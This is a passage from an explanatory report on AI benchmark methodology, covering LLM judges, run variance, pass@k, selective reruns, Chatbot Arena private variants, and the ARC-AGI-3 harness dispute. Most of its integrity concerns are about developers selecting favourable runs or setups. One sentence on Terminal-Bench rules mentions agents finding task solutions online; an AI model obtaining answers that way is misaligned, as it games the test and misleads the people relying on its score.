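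An anchor set can also give a wrong estimate of the shift in scores. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the wider pool. In a later test of the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Some anchors in this study were deliberately constructed as clean or flawed examples. A random sample of real outputs would give a better estimate of the shift in a published score, though deliberately chosen examples are more useful for detecting a judge that no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

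### Panels of judges and self-preference

Repeated votes by one judge add little, because a panel cannot average out errors its members share. Yang and colleagues had the smallest Qwen3 model vote several times on each LLMBar comparison. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five was right 48.2%. The errors of repeated votes by Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes contain about as much information as one. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

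Adding weak judges is a poor substitute for finding a strong one. GLM-5.1 was right on 90.0% of the LLMBar comparisons and Qwen3 32B on 67.8%. Even if three judges as accurate as Qwen3 32B made independent errors, their majority would be right only 76% of the time, and matching GLM-5.1 would take about a dozen of them. In a panel with one strong judge and two weak ones, the weak judges can outvote the strong one on the hard answers for which it was needed. A panel is easier to justify when its members are similar in strength and come from different developers. DeShong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such a panel of small judges tracked human ratings better than one large judge did.

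The other argument for mixed panels is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model or model family. Earlier research documented this tendency and linked it to how familiar the text is to the judge. A judge may also rate its own family highly because the work is good, so measuring self-preference requires a control. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 classified OpenAI models' responses as refusals, the desirable outcome, 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. For Anthropic's models, the difference was 0.10 points. The first result is barely significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after correcting for two comparisons. A one-point bias would matter only when comparing closely matched models.

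DeShong and colleagues also compared each judge with a control from another family and detected no family preference. However, both models under test had been trained on coaching examples written by Claude, which may have removed the style of their original families. Fiedler's biology results show why the control is needed. Gemma 4 was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than at judging Qwen's, but Mistral Large had the same difficulty (a J of 0.09 against 0.38), so the gap doesn't show a family effect.

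A judge can favor its own answers and still mark them more strictly than humans do. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8% of its own fire-safety answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it was stricter than the human markers. It may have been even stricter with other models' answers, but this can't be checked without human marks on those answers.

For most evaluations, the best way to spend a limited budget is to use one strong judge, validated on human marks for each model, and have a second judge from a different developer score a sample. A person can decide where the two judges disagree, and the evaluator should also have people mark some of the answers on which the judges agree. If either judge has the same developer as a model being compared, the evaluator should publish the second judge's scores separately instead of averaging them in, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on who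 made the judge.

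## When an evaluation can be rerun, which result should count?

A model's score usually changes when an evaluation is rerun, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If an evaluator has several scores for one model, the choice of which to publish can change the result by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The safest default is for the evaluator to set the number of runs before starting and publish the mean score. Making these choices after seeing the scores usually biases the result.

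### Another run, or other questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which a model always solves 40, never solves 40, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its expected score is 50%. Only the results on those 20 items can change between runs. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number solved, so the total variance is 5 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 percentage points.

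That is the uncertainty in what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, on these items alone. The uncertainty in generalized accuracy is larger, because another set of 100 items might contain 46 that the model always solves, or 34. If the evaluator draws 100 new items and runs them once, the model has a 50% chance of passing each one, and the standard deviation of the score is √(0.25/100), or 5 points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance over new items into two parts:

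$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

for $N$ items and $R$ runs. Here $\sigma_b^2$ is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between attempts at one item. In the example they are 0.20 and 0.05. More runs shrink only the second part:

| Runs of the same 100 items | Standard error for these items | Standard error for items of this kind |
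|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.5 |

Running 500 different items once takes as many attempts as running 100 items five times, but gives a standard error of 1.0 instead of 2.2. If new items cost nothing, adding them would therefore always be better than rerunning old ones. When a new item costs $c_p$ and an attempt costs $c_g$, the best number of runs per item is $\sqrt{\mu_w c_p / (\sigma_b^2 c_g)}$. In the example, this is five runs if writing and checking an item costs 100 times as much as one attempt.

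A common mistake is to treat five runs of 100 items as 500 independent marks. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is more than twice the correct figure for these items and less than half the correct figure for new ones. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about the same size in real data from 16 models that each attempted 99 recent programming problems five times. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were indistinguishable. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because a model passed all five times or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more on a benchmark with many medium-difficulty problems.

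A better average can also depend on a few tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top models on each of ten public leaderboards that average over several tasks or datasets. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks. To pass them all, it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, lead by more than a small margin relative to the variation between tasks, and keep its lead after a fifth of the tasks were removed. The last check is harsh because the tasks removed are the ones that favour the leader most. Oh's result is a good reason not to call a model generally superior, but it doesn't show that the averages are wrong.

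### How far identical runs differ in practice

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It used two harnesses and two temperature settings and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That range would widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it in any of the six comparisons. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

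Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, takes its method from Bjarnason and colleagues. Their power analysis calls for about nine runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point, given a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks used, so even 36 runs might not show which agent would do better on 500 others.

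Scores vary more between runs on small benchmarks than on large ones. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs for every score. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 on a 100-question test of long documents, compared with an average of 0.2 or less on the large benchmarks. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so these figures are more reliable for groups of benchmarks than for any one result.

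A model's total score can stay stable across runs even when its results on many single items change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point index. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The study used a mid-range model to expose such variation, and a very strong or very weak one would probably show less. Most of the variance in the index came from whether the agent finished the task, and little came from the model judge's scores.

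### Five scores from the same ten runs

The table shows five rules applied to the model in the worked example. The last column shows how much the published figure would vary if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure on the same items.

| Rule | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First run only | 50.0 | 2.2 |
| Mean of ten runs | 50.0 | 0.7 |
| Best of ten runs | 53.4 | 1.3 |
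| Share of items solved at least once in ten tries | 60.0 | 0.1 |
| Share of items solved in all ten tries | 40.0 | 0.1 |

The first run has the same expected score as the mean of all runs, so reporting it is noisy but fair, provided that it really was the first. Reporting the best of ten runs instead adds about 3.4 points. The best of ten also varies less from one set of runs to the next than a single run does, which makes the inflated score look more reproducible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, warns against picking the best run after looking at the results. The best-of-ten score also has no practical meaning, since a user who makes one attempt per task should expect 50% and one who retries every task up to ten times can expect nearly 60%.

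The last two rows are legitimate measures with names of their own. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. An evaluator with $m$ runs of each item can estimate both without making new ones. If $s$ of an item's runs succeeded and $f$ failed, the item contributes

$$1 - \binom{f}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \;\text{ to pass@}k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \;\text{ to pass}^{\wedge}k$$

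and each score is the average over all items. The fractions count groups of runs. Ten runs contain 45 possible pairs. If three of the ten runs succeeded, 21 pairs contain no success and 3 pairs contain two, so the item contributes 24/45 = 53% to pass@2 and 3/45 = 7% to pass^2.

The two measures can be far apart. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Neither figure can be calculated from the 34.4% alone. If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

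Pass@k is the right measure when something can identify a successful attempt, such as a proof checker or a set of tests the user already has. Without such a check, the user can't tell which attempt is correct. Pass^k suits work that runs unattended, where each failure does harm. Safety tests often need to count a single failure in any attempt as failing the test, since an attacker can keep trying. If a harmful answer appears in 1% of independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once in 100 attempts. Scores with different values of $k$ are not comparable, and comparing one model's pass@5 with a rival's single-attempt score can make the weaker model look better.

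### Trying again after an unwelcome score

Suppose a model has to pass a test before release and has a 20% chance of passing on each try. If the developer can try up to five times and stop at the first pass, the probability that the model passes is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. If all five tries count and the model must pass at least three, the probability is about 6%.

Even a single selective rerun biases the result. In the worked example, a developer who runs the evaluation once and reruns it only if the score is below 50% will make a second run about 41% of the time. Publishing the second score in those cases raises the expected result by 0.9 points. Averaging the two scores still raises it by 0.4 points, because a first score that is high by luck is never averaged with a second, probably lower one. This bias can arise even if every run is done correctly. A critic who reruns only surprisingly high scores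 biases the result downward in the same way.

An evaluator who fixes the stopping rule beforehand can use early results to decide how many more runs to make, for example when collecting repeated verdicts from a judge. The evaluator then has to calculate the error rate for the whole procedure, including the chances to stop early.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select among versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, providers could test several variants, see the results privately and put only one on the leaderboard. Visitors to the site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers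 between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected comparisons from the live site from January to March 2025 to find models being tested under temporary names, and counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest rating in each batch. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to the leaderboard. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes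 on the leaderboard.

LMArena answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrank as new votes arrived. It noted that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. It also argued that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the testing policy had been public since March 2024.

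LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. The ratings of the identical copies had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the highest rating among 27 equally good copies would be about 20 points too high on average, or about 12 with three times as many votes. The simulated 100 points would require much larger differences between variants, some of which would be real differences in quality, so a provider that found and released its best variant would be releasing a better model.

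The overlap between the two ratings' intervals is a weaker reply. It shows that the ratings are consistent with equal quality, which was already known because the copies were identical. A provider that can choose between the ratings still gains 17 points from luck alone.

Both sides are partly right about secrecy. The policy from LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models and let providers withdraw them. But LMArena did not promise to state explicitly that a provider could test several variants until its reply, and readers of the leaderboard could not learn how many scores a published one had been chosen from.

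Two other disputes concern data more than selection. LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8%, when official statistics gave 40.9%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data could raise a model's score by up to 112% in relative terms. They measured this on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of 500 questions judged by a model, and LMArena fairly objected that this did not show an equal gain on the live site.

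By October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explicitly allowed several private variants. If a provider releases a model after private testing, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. If a model joins the leaderboard shortly before its official release, the provider must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It did not adopt their two main proposals, to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

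New votes are a good remedy because they come with new requests from new visitors, so luck with the earlier votes or questions doesn't carry over. A score computed from the new votes alone removes the bias, which pooling them with the old votes would only reduce. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one recalculation from new votes alone, in July 2026, when Arena recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1. Arena gave no reason in the log.

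### How much selection a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many there could have been with a published lead still statistically significant. If the developer tried only one variant, the lead must be 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the developer chose the best of 27 independent variants, it must be about 2.9. Variants of one model tend to solve the same items, so choosing the best one benefits less from chance. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 related variants had the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

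The answer depends on how similar the variants' scores are, which outsiders can't observe. The similarity is also easy to misjudge. In one family of related models, results on individual items had a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers pooled all items, but the correlation of the leaderboard's score was only 0.46. That score averages several benchmarks equally, so the smallest benchmark contributes most of the noise. A developer could show how similar the scores are by publishing the losing variants' results.

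Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. Even with no allowance for selection, only three of the leads passed the test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection therefore matters mostly for the few leads large enough to be meaningful before accounting for it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that held second place on Chatbot Arena was a different one. According to The Decoder (2025), the released version ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena tested it a few days later. The news outlet added that score differences between models were often small, so the drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality.

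The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the site faulted Meta for not making it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A version of the ranking that adjusts for style had already put the model fifth. Meta had partly disclosed the customization in its launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, by crediting the rating of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". A reader would have had to notice those words and guess that the downloadable model was a different one.

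Some critics went further and accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it in a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users saw to unfinished implementations.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had improved its scores by entering different models in different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported the interview in January 2026. His account suggests that the selection went beyond Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, whose denial concerned training on test questions. LeCun was well placed to hear about the selection but was not running the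 project. He had recently claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after open disagreements with the company, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Repeated runs would not have exposed the problem, because the experimental version could have scored 1,417 every time and buyers would still have learned little about the model they could use. A developer who reports several benchmarks should therefore run them all on one fixed model, in the form customers will get, and label any exception next to the score.

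### What a rerun policy has to settle

Before the first run, the evaluator writes down the number of runs and how they will combine into a score. Three to five runs and their mean are enough for many purposes, but a claim about a difference of a point or two needs a power calculation. Current practice varies widely:

| Evaluator | Runs | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, November 2026 | One | That run, without averaging |
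| Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, for Terminal-Bench 2.1, June 2026 | At least five attempts per task | All submitted attempts |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), on particle physics software | One designated run | That run, with five repeats of ten models as a check |
| *Jais 3*, a developer's own report | Three | Mean, with the standard deviation |

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which helps explain why it makes only one. Its single-run rule prevents anyone from picking the best result but does not reduce the noise. An inexpensive compromise is to repeat the evaluation for only some models, as *HEPToolBench* did for ten. The number of tasks they passed, out of 28, had an average standard deviation of 0.94. *HEPToolBench* concludes that a single run can support large differences but not rankings that depend on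 one or two tasks.

The evaluator also lists in advance the faults that void a run, such as a crash of the evaluator's server, a wrong setting, or an answer that the provider's service cut off. An answer that breaks off because the model used up its token allowance should count as the model's failure. The distinction can be hard to draw. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, raised its time limit to eight hours per task in version 4.0 so that strong models would rarely hit it. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time and token limits, and the developers acknowledge that a higher token setting they had not enabled might have helped. An evaluator who discovers this after the run can publish a second result with the new setting, but should not replace the first without saying so.

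Some faults in an evaluation raise the score, and a developer has little reason to look for those. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that the company OpenBlock Labs had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of five. The organisers replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. Under the later rules in Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt in which the model finds the solution online scores zero rather than being voided, because voiding it would give the model another try. Submitters must also provide full records of every passing attempt, which catches undeserved passes but not undeserved failures. This is reasonable, because submitters have every motive to find undeserved failures themselves.

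The same check for faults has to cover high and low scores, preferably through a program that reads the logs before anyone sees the scores. The instructions for Harbor, the software that handles Terminal-Bench submissions, allow submitters to "rerun failed tasks" and attach the new attempts. This vague rule is harmless if "failed" means that the software crashed, but it biases the score if "failed" includes wrong answers. In the worked example, if a developer makes five attempts per item and adds five more wherever fewer than three succeeded, the score rises by about 0.9 points even though every attempt counts. Replacing each failed attempt with one new attempt would raise it by 5 points.

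Voiding attempts can distort a score if long or difficult tasks crash more often. The evaluator should publish the number of void attempts and a second score that counts them as failures. If 4 of 100 items never finish and the model solves 50 of the rest, the score is 52% without those items and 50% if they count as failures, so a one-point lead over another model means very little.

Finally, the evaluator keeps every run and discloses it. Harbor makes submitted runs public and generally does not allow their deletion, but its rules do not cover runs that a developer made and never submitted. The ARC Prize Foundation largely avoids this problem by running the tests itself. It publishes results no later than 30 days after a model's public release, regardless of its sponsors' preferences. If it omits a reasoning level because the provider's service kept failing, it explains the omission.

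Developers can't reasonably publish every test they run while building a model. They can instead freeze the final version and start the official runs from scratch, so that no lucky earlier run counts. The result can still depend on luck in which questions were used. If the developer chose the version because it did well on a particular set of 100 questions, it will probably do well on them again, and only new questions can show whether it is better in general.

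Disclosing the runs lets an outsider tell whether a rerun contradicts the published score. In the worked example, a difference between two single runs of the same model is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 6.2 points. For two means of five runs, the threshold is 2.8 points. If the gap is smaller, it is sensible to pool all the runs from both sides. A larger gap suggests that the two parties did not run the same test, and the first things to compare are the model version and the harness.

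## What if the parties dispute the test setup and not the marking?

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same items, mark every output correctly and still publish scores 25 points apart. One may have given the model more memory, a higher token limit or better tools, or reached it through a different company's servers. Both scores can be accurate, since each measures the model in one setup. The parties then have to find out which difference in setup caused the gap, and which setup suits the question they want to answer.

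### Prompts, harnesses and providers

The research group Epoch AI runs many benchmarks and has measured several of these effects on models from 2025. It compared how four popular software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each library had its own prompt, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the model gpt-oss, the average score moved between 74% and 80%, a gap of about 12 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing anything. Noise between runs would therefore explain the range just as well as configuration, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed it to configuration.

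The harness has a much clearer effect when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both gaps are larger than any that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs on that benchmark.

Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the company that hosted them. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's description of the chart. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned truncated answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly therefore scores 40% if half its requests fail, so the providers' service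 probably explains much of the gap. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing scores on its benchmark pages.

Other faults produce no error message. The service that relayed requests to Amazon Bedrock did not pass on the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help. Results can also differ between one company's interfaces. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the Chat Completions format that most providers support.

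### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

A dispute over settings of this kind in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, became public in July 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The model gets no instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The official harness was generic, with no tools and the same prompt for every model. The Decoder reported at the launch in March that the Foundation chose this design to measure the model's own general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into a system built for the task. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

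GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, although ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the short testing window left time for only one reasoning level. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's result and looked through the model's attempts. It took the idea from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which had examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two earlier low-scoring models.

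OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traced much of Sol's trouble to two features of the harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its record of early moves.

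OpenAI reran the public games through its newer Responses interface, using two settings. Retained reasoning kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and compaction replaced the history with a summary when it got too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set the 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%. Those two figures come from different games as well as different harnesses:

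| Harness | Games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Semi-private | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Official | Public | 13.3% | – |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% | – |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private games for its leaderboard and does not publish them. If the new settings had tripled Sol's score on those games too, Sol would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. The tripling might not carry over, and Opus 5 might also have gained from better settings. The Decoder expected Opus 5 to score higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. OpenAI's test is good evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score, but not that Sol was the better player.

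OpenAI argued that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, keep available. The official harness therefore tested Sol differently from how OpenAI's own products use it. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. But the comparison is fair only if the shared harness handicaps every model about equally. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it had, the test conditions were unequal.

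Still, OpenAI searched for a fault because its own score was low, and it did not run the same search for other companies' models. If an evaluator adapts the setup only for developers who complain, the ranking will favour developers who have the staff to investigate.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings that every customer could use and nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

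The Duke result supports Chollet's line. A hand-made harness contains its makers' knowledge of particular games, while a summary of past moves is useful in any long game. The line is harder to apply to a general feature that a provider has tuned on similar puzzles. Outsiders can check whether every customer has access to the feature, but they can't easily check why the provider developed it.

### Two scores for each model

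By September, ARC Prize had adopted both approaches, as its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. In November, ARC Prize again reported results from both harnesses for OpenAI's next models, and the blogger thezvi quotes the figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

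| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, $26,098 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |

These GPT-6 Astra scores are the best from each harness and come from different reasoning levels. At the maximum reasoning level in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

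The adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* overstates its criticism when it describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. A better objection is that ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. An outsider can repeat the run but can't fully inspect what the model carried from one move to the next.

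Publishing two scores also creates a risk that readers will compare the wrong pair. Many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. In the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. Readers could make the same mistake with ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, with no harness beside either figure. The harness has to be given with each score, for example as "62.7% (standard)", because news stories that quote the score will not include a note from elsewhere on the site.

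### Equal conditions and best performance

A standard harness runs every model in the same software to show how they compare, while an adapted harness shows what a model can do when someone sets it up well. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and using leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to measure the limits of current ability. It warns that tailoring the harness to each model makes comparisons harder and risks optimising for the benchmark itself.

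Using the same software for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a model may depend on a feature that the software leaves out, so a lead in one standard harness may disappear in another. The best-performance score, by contrast, depends on how hard someone searched for good settings. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks in that setup, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found the right setup yet. To keep the search from inflating the score, the evaluator can tune the harness on separate items and freeze it before the test.

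Neither kind of harness is automatically fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their earlier thoughts, so a harness that preserves reasoning resembles their situation more closely than one that discards it. But the testers had no code interpreter. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own programs, and treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

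### When a decision needs one number

Two labelled scores are enough if the reader wants to understand a model or if both scores lead to the same decision. GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6.2 Sol in both harnesses, so a reader who only needs their order does not have to choose between the harnesses. Astra's lead is 15.4 points in the standard harness and 1.8 in the adapted one, where both models are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them.

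Suppose a rule applies to any model that scores at least 60%. GPT-6.2 Sol scores below that in the standard harness and far above it in the adapted one. Averaging the two scores gives about 77%, which doesn't describe the model's performance in either setup. Whoever makes the rule has to name the harness before seeing the scores, and the right choice depends on what the rule is for.

A company buying a model should use the score from the harness it will deploy. If no published setup matches, a small test of its own is more useful than either leaderboard figure. Safety rules about dangerous abilities should rely on the highest score a determined evaluator can obtain, because a person who wants to misuse a model can also choose the settings. The evaluator should also try harnesses built for the task, which Chollet reasonably excludes from a leaderboard, because a malicious user could build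 one too.

For a ranking, the organiser can either use the standard harness or let every developer propose general settings under the same deadline and spending limit. The second option takes more work, but it addresses OpenAI's objection without favouring OpenAI.

Developers and evaluators can also settle much of this before the run. When the outside evaluator METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Such a guide makes an evaluator less likely to handicap the model by accident. It also gives the developer some influence over the test, so the evaluator should publish the guide or list the recommendations it followed. METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post.

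### What an outsider needs to repeat a result

The name of the benchmark and the model is far too little information to reproduce a score. An outsider needs at least the following:

| What to disclose | An example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning level | GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on the level |
| Provider, interface and dates of the run | GLM-4.6 ranged from about 80% to below 40% across providers |
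| Harness code, prompts and tools | Switching harnesses moved coding scores by up to 15 points |
| Handling of memory and long conversations | Two such settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
| Temperature and limits on tokens, time and spending | Some providers cut off answers below their advertised token limit |
| Rules for retries and failed requests | Epoch AI's provider test counted persistent errors as wrong answers |
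| Items attempted and omitted | OpenAI ran only 477 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models |
| Every output, its mark and the cost | Without the outputs, nobody can tell a wrong answer from a broken request |

Epoch AI publishes the prompt, response and score for each question, along with the code for the evaluation. It has also disclosed that it tests OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI advises against. Anyone who suspects that this choice lowers OpenAI's scores can therefore test whether it does.

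The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its code, model settings and replays, and declares any tools it gives a model. Outsiders can repeat its tests only on the public games, because publishing the others would spoil them. Its written rules also don't fully describe what happened in each run. The standard run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24,200, although the rules set a cap of $10,000. The foundation therefore has to report the actual settings and cost of each run with the score.

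Full disclosure also lets readers judge whether an unequal comparison matters. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. To erase the lead, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on the nine missing tasks than on the rest, which is very unlikely. Fable also ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra did not, so the difference in settings probably did not create Astra's lead.

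### Changing one setting at a time

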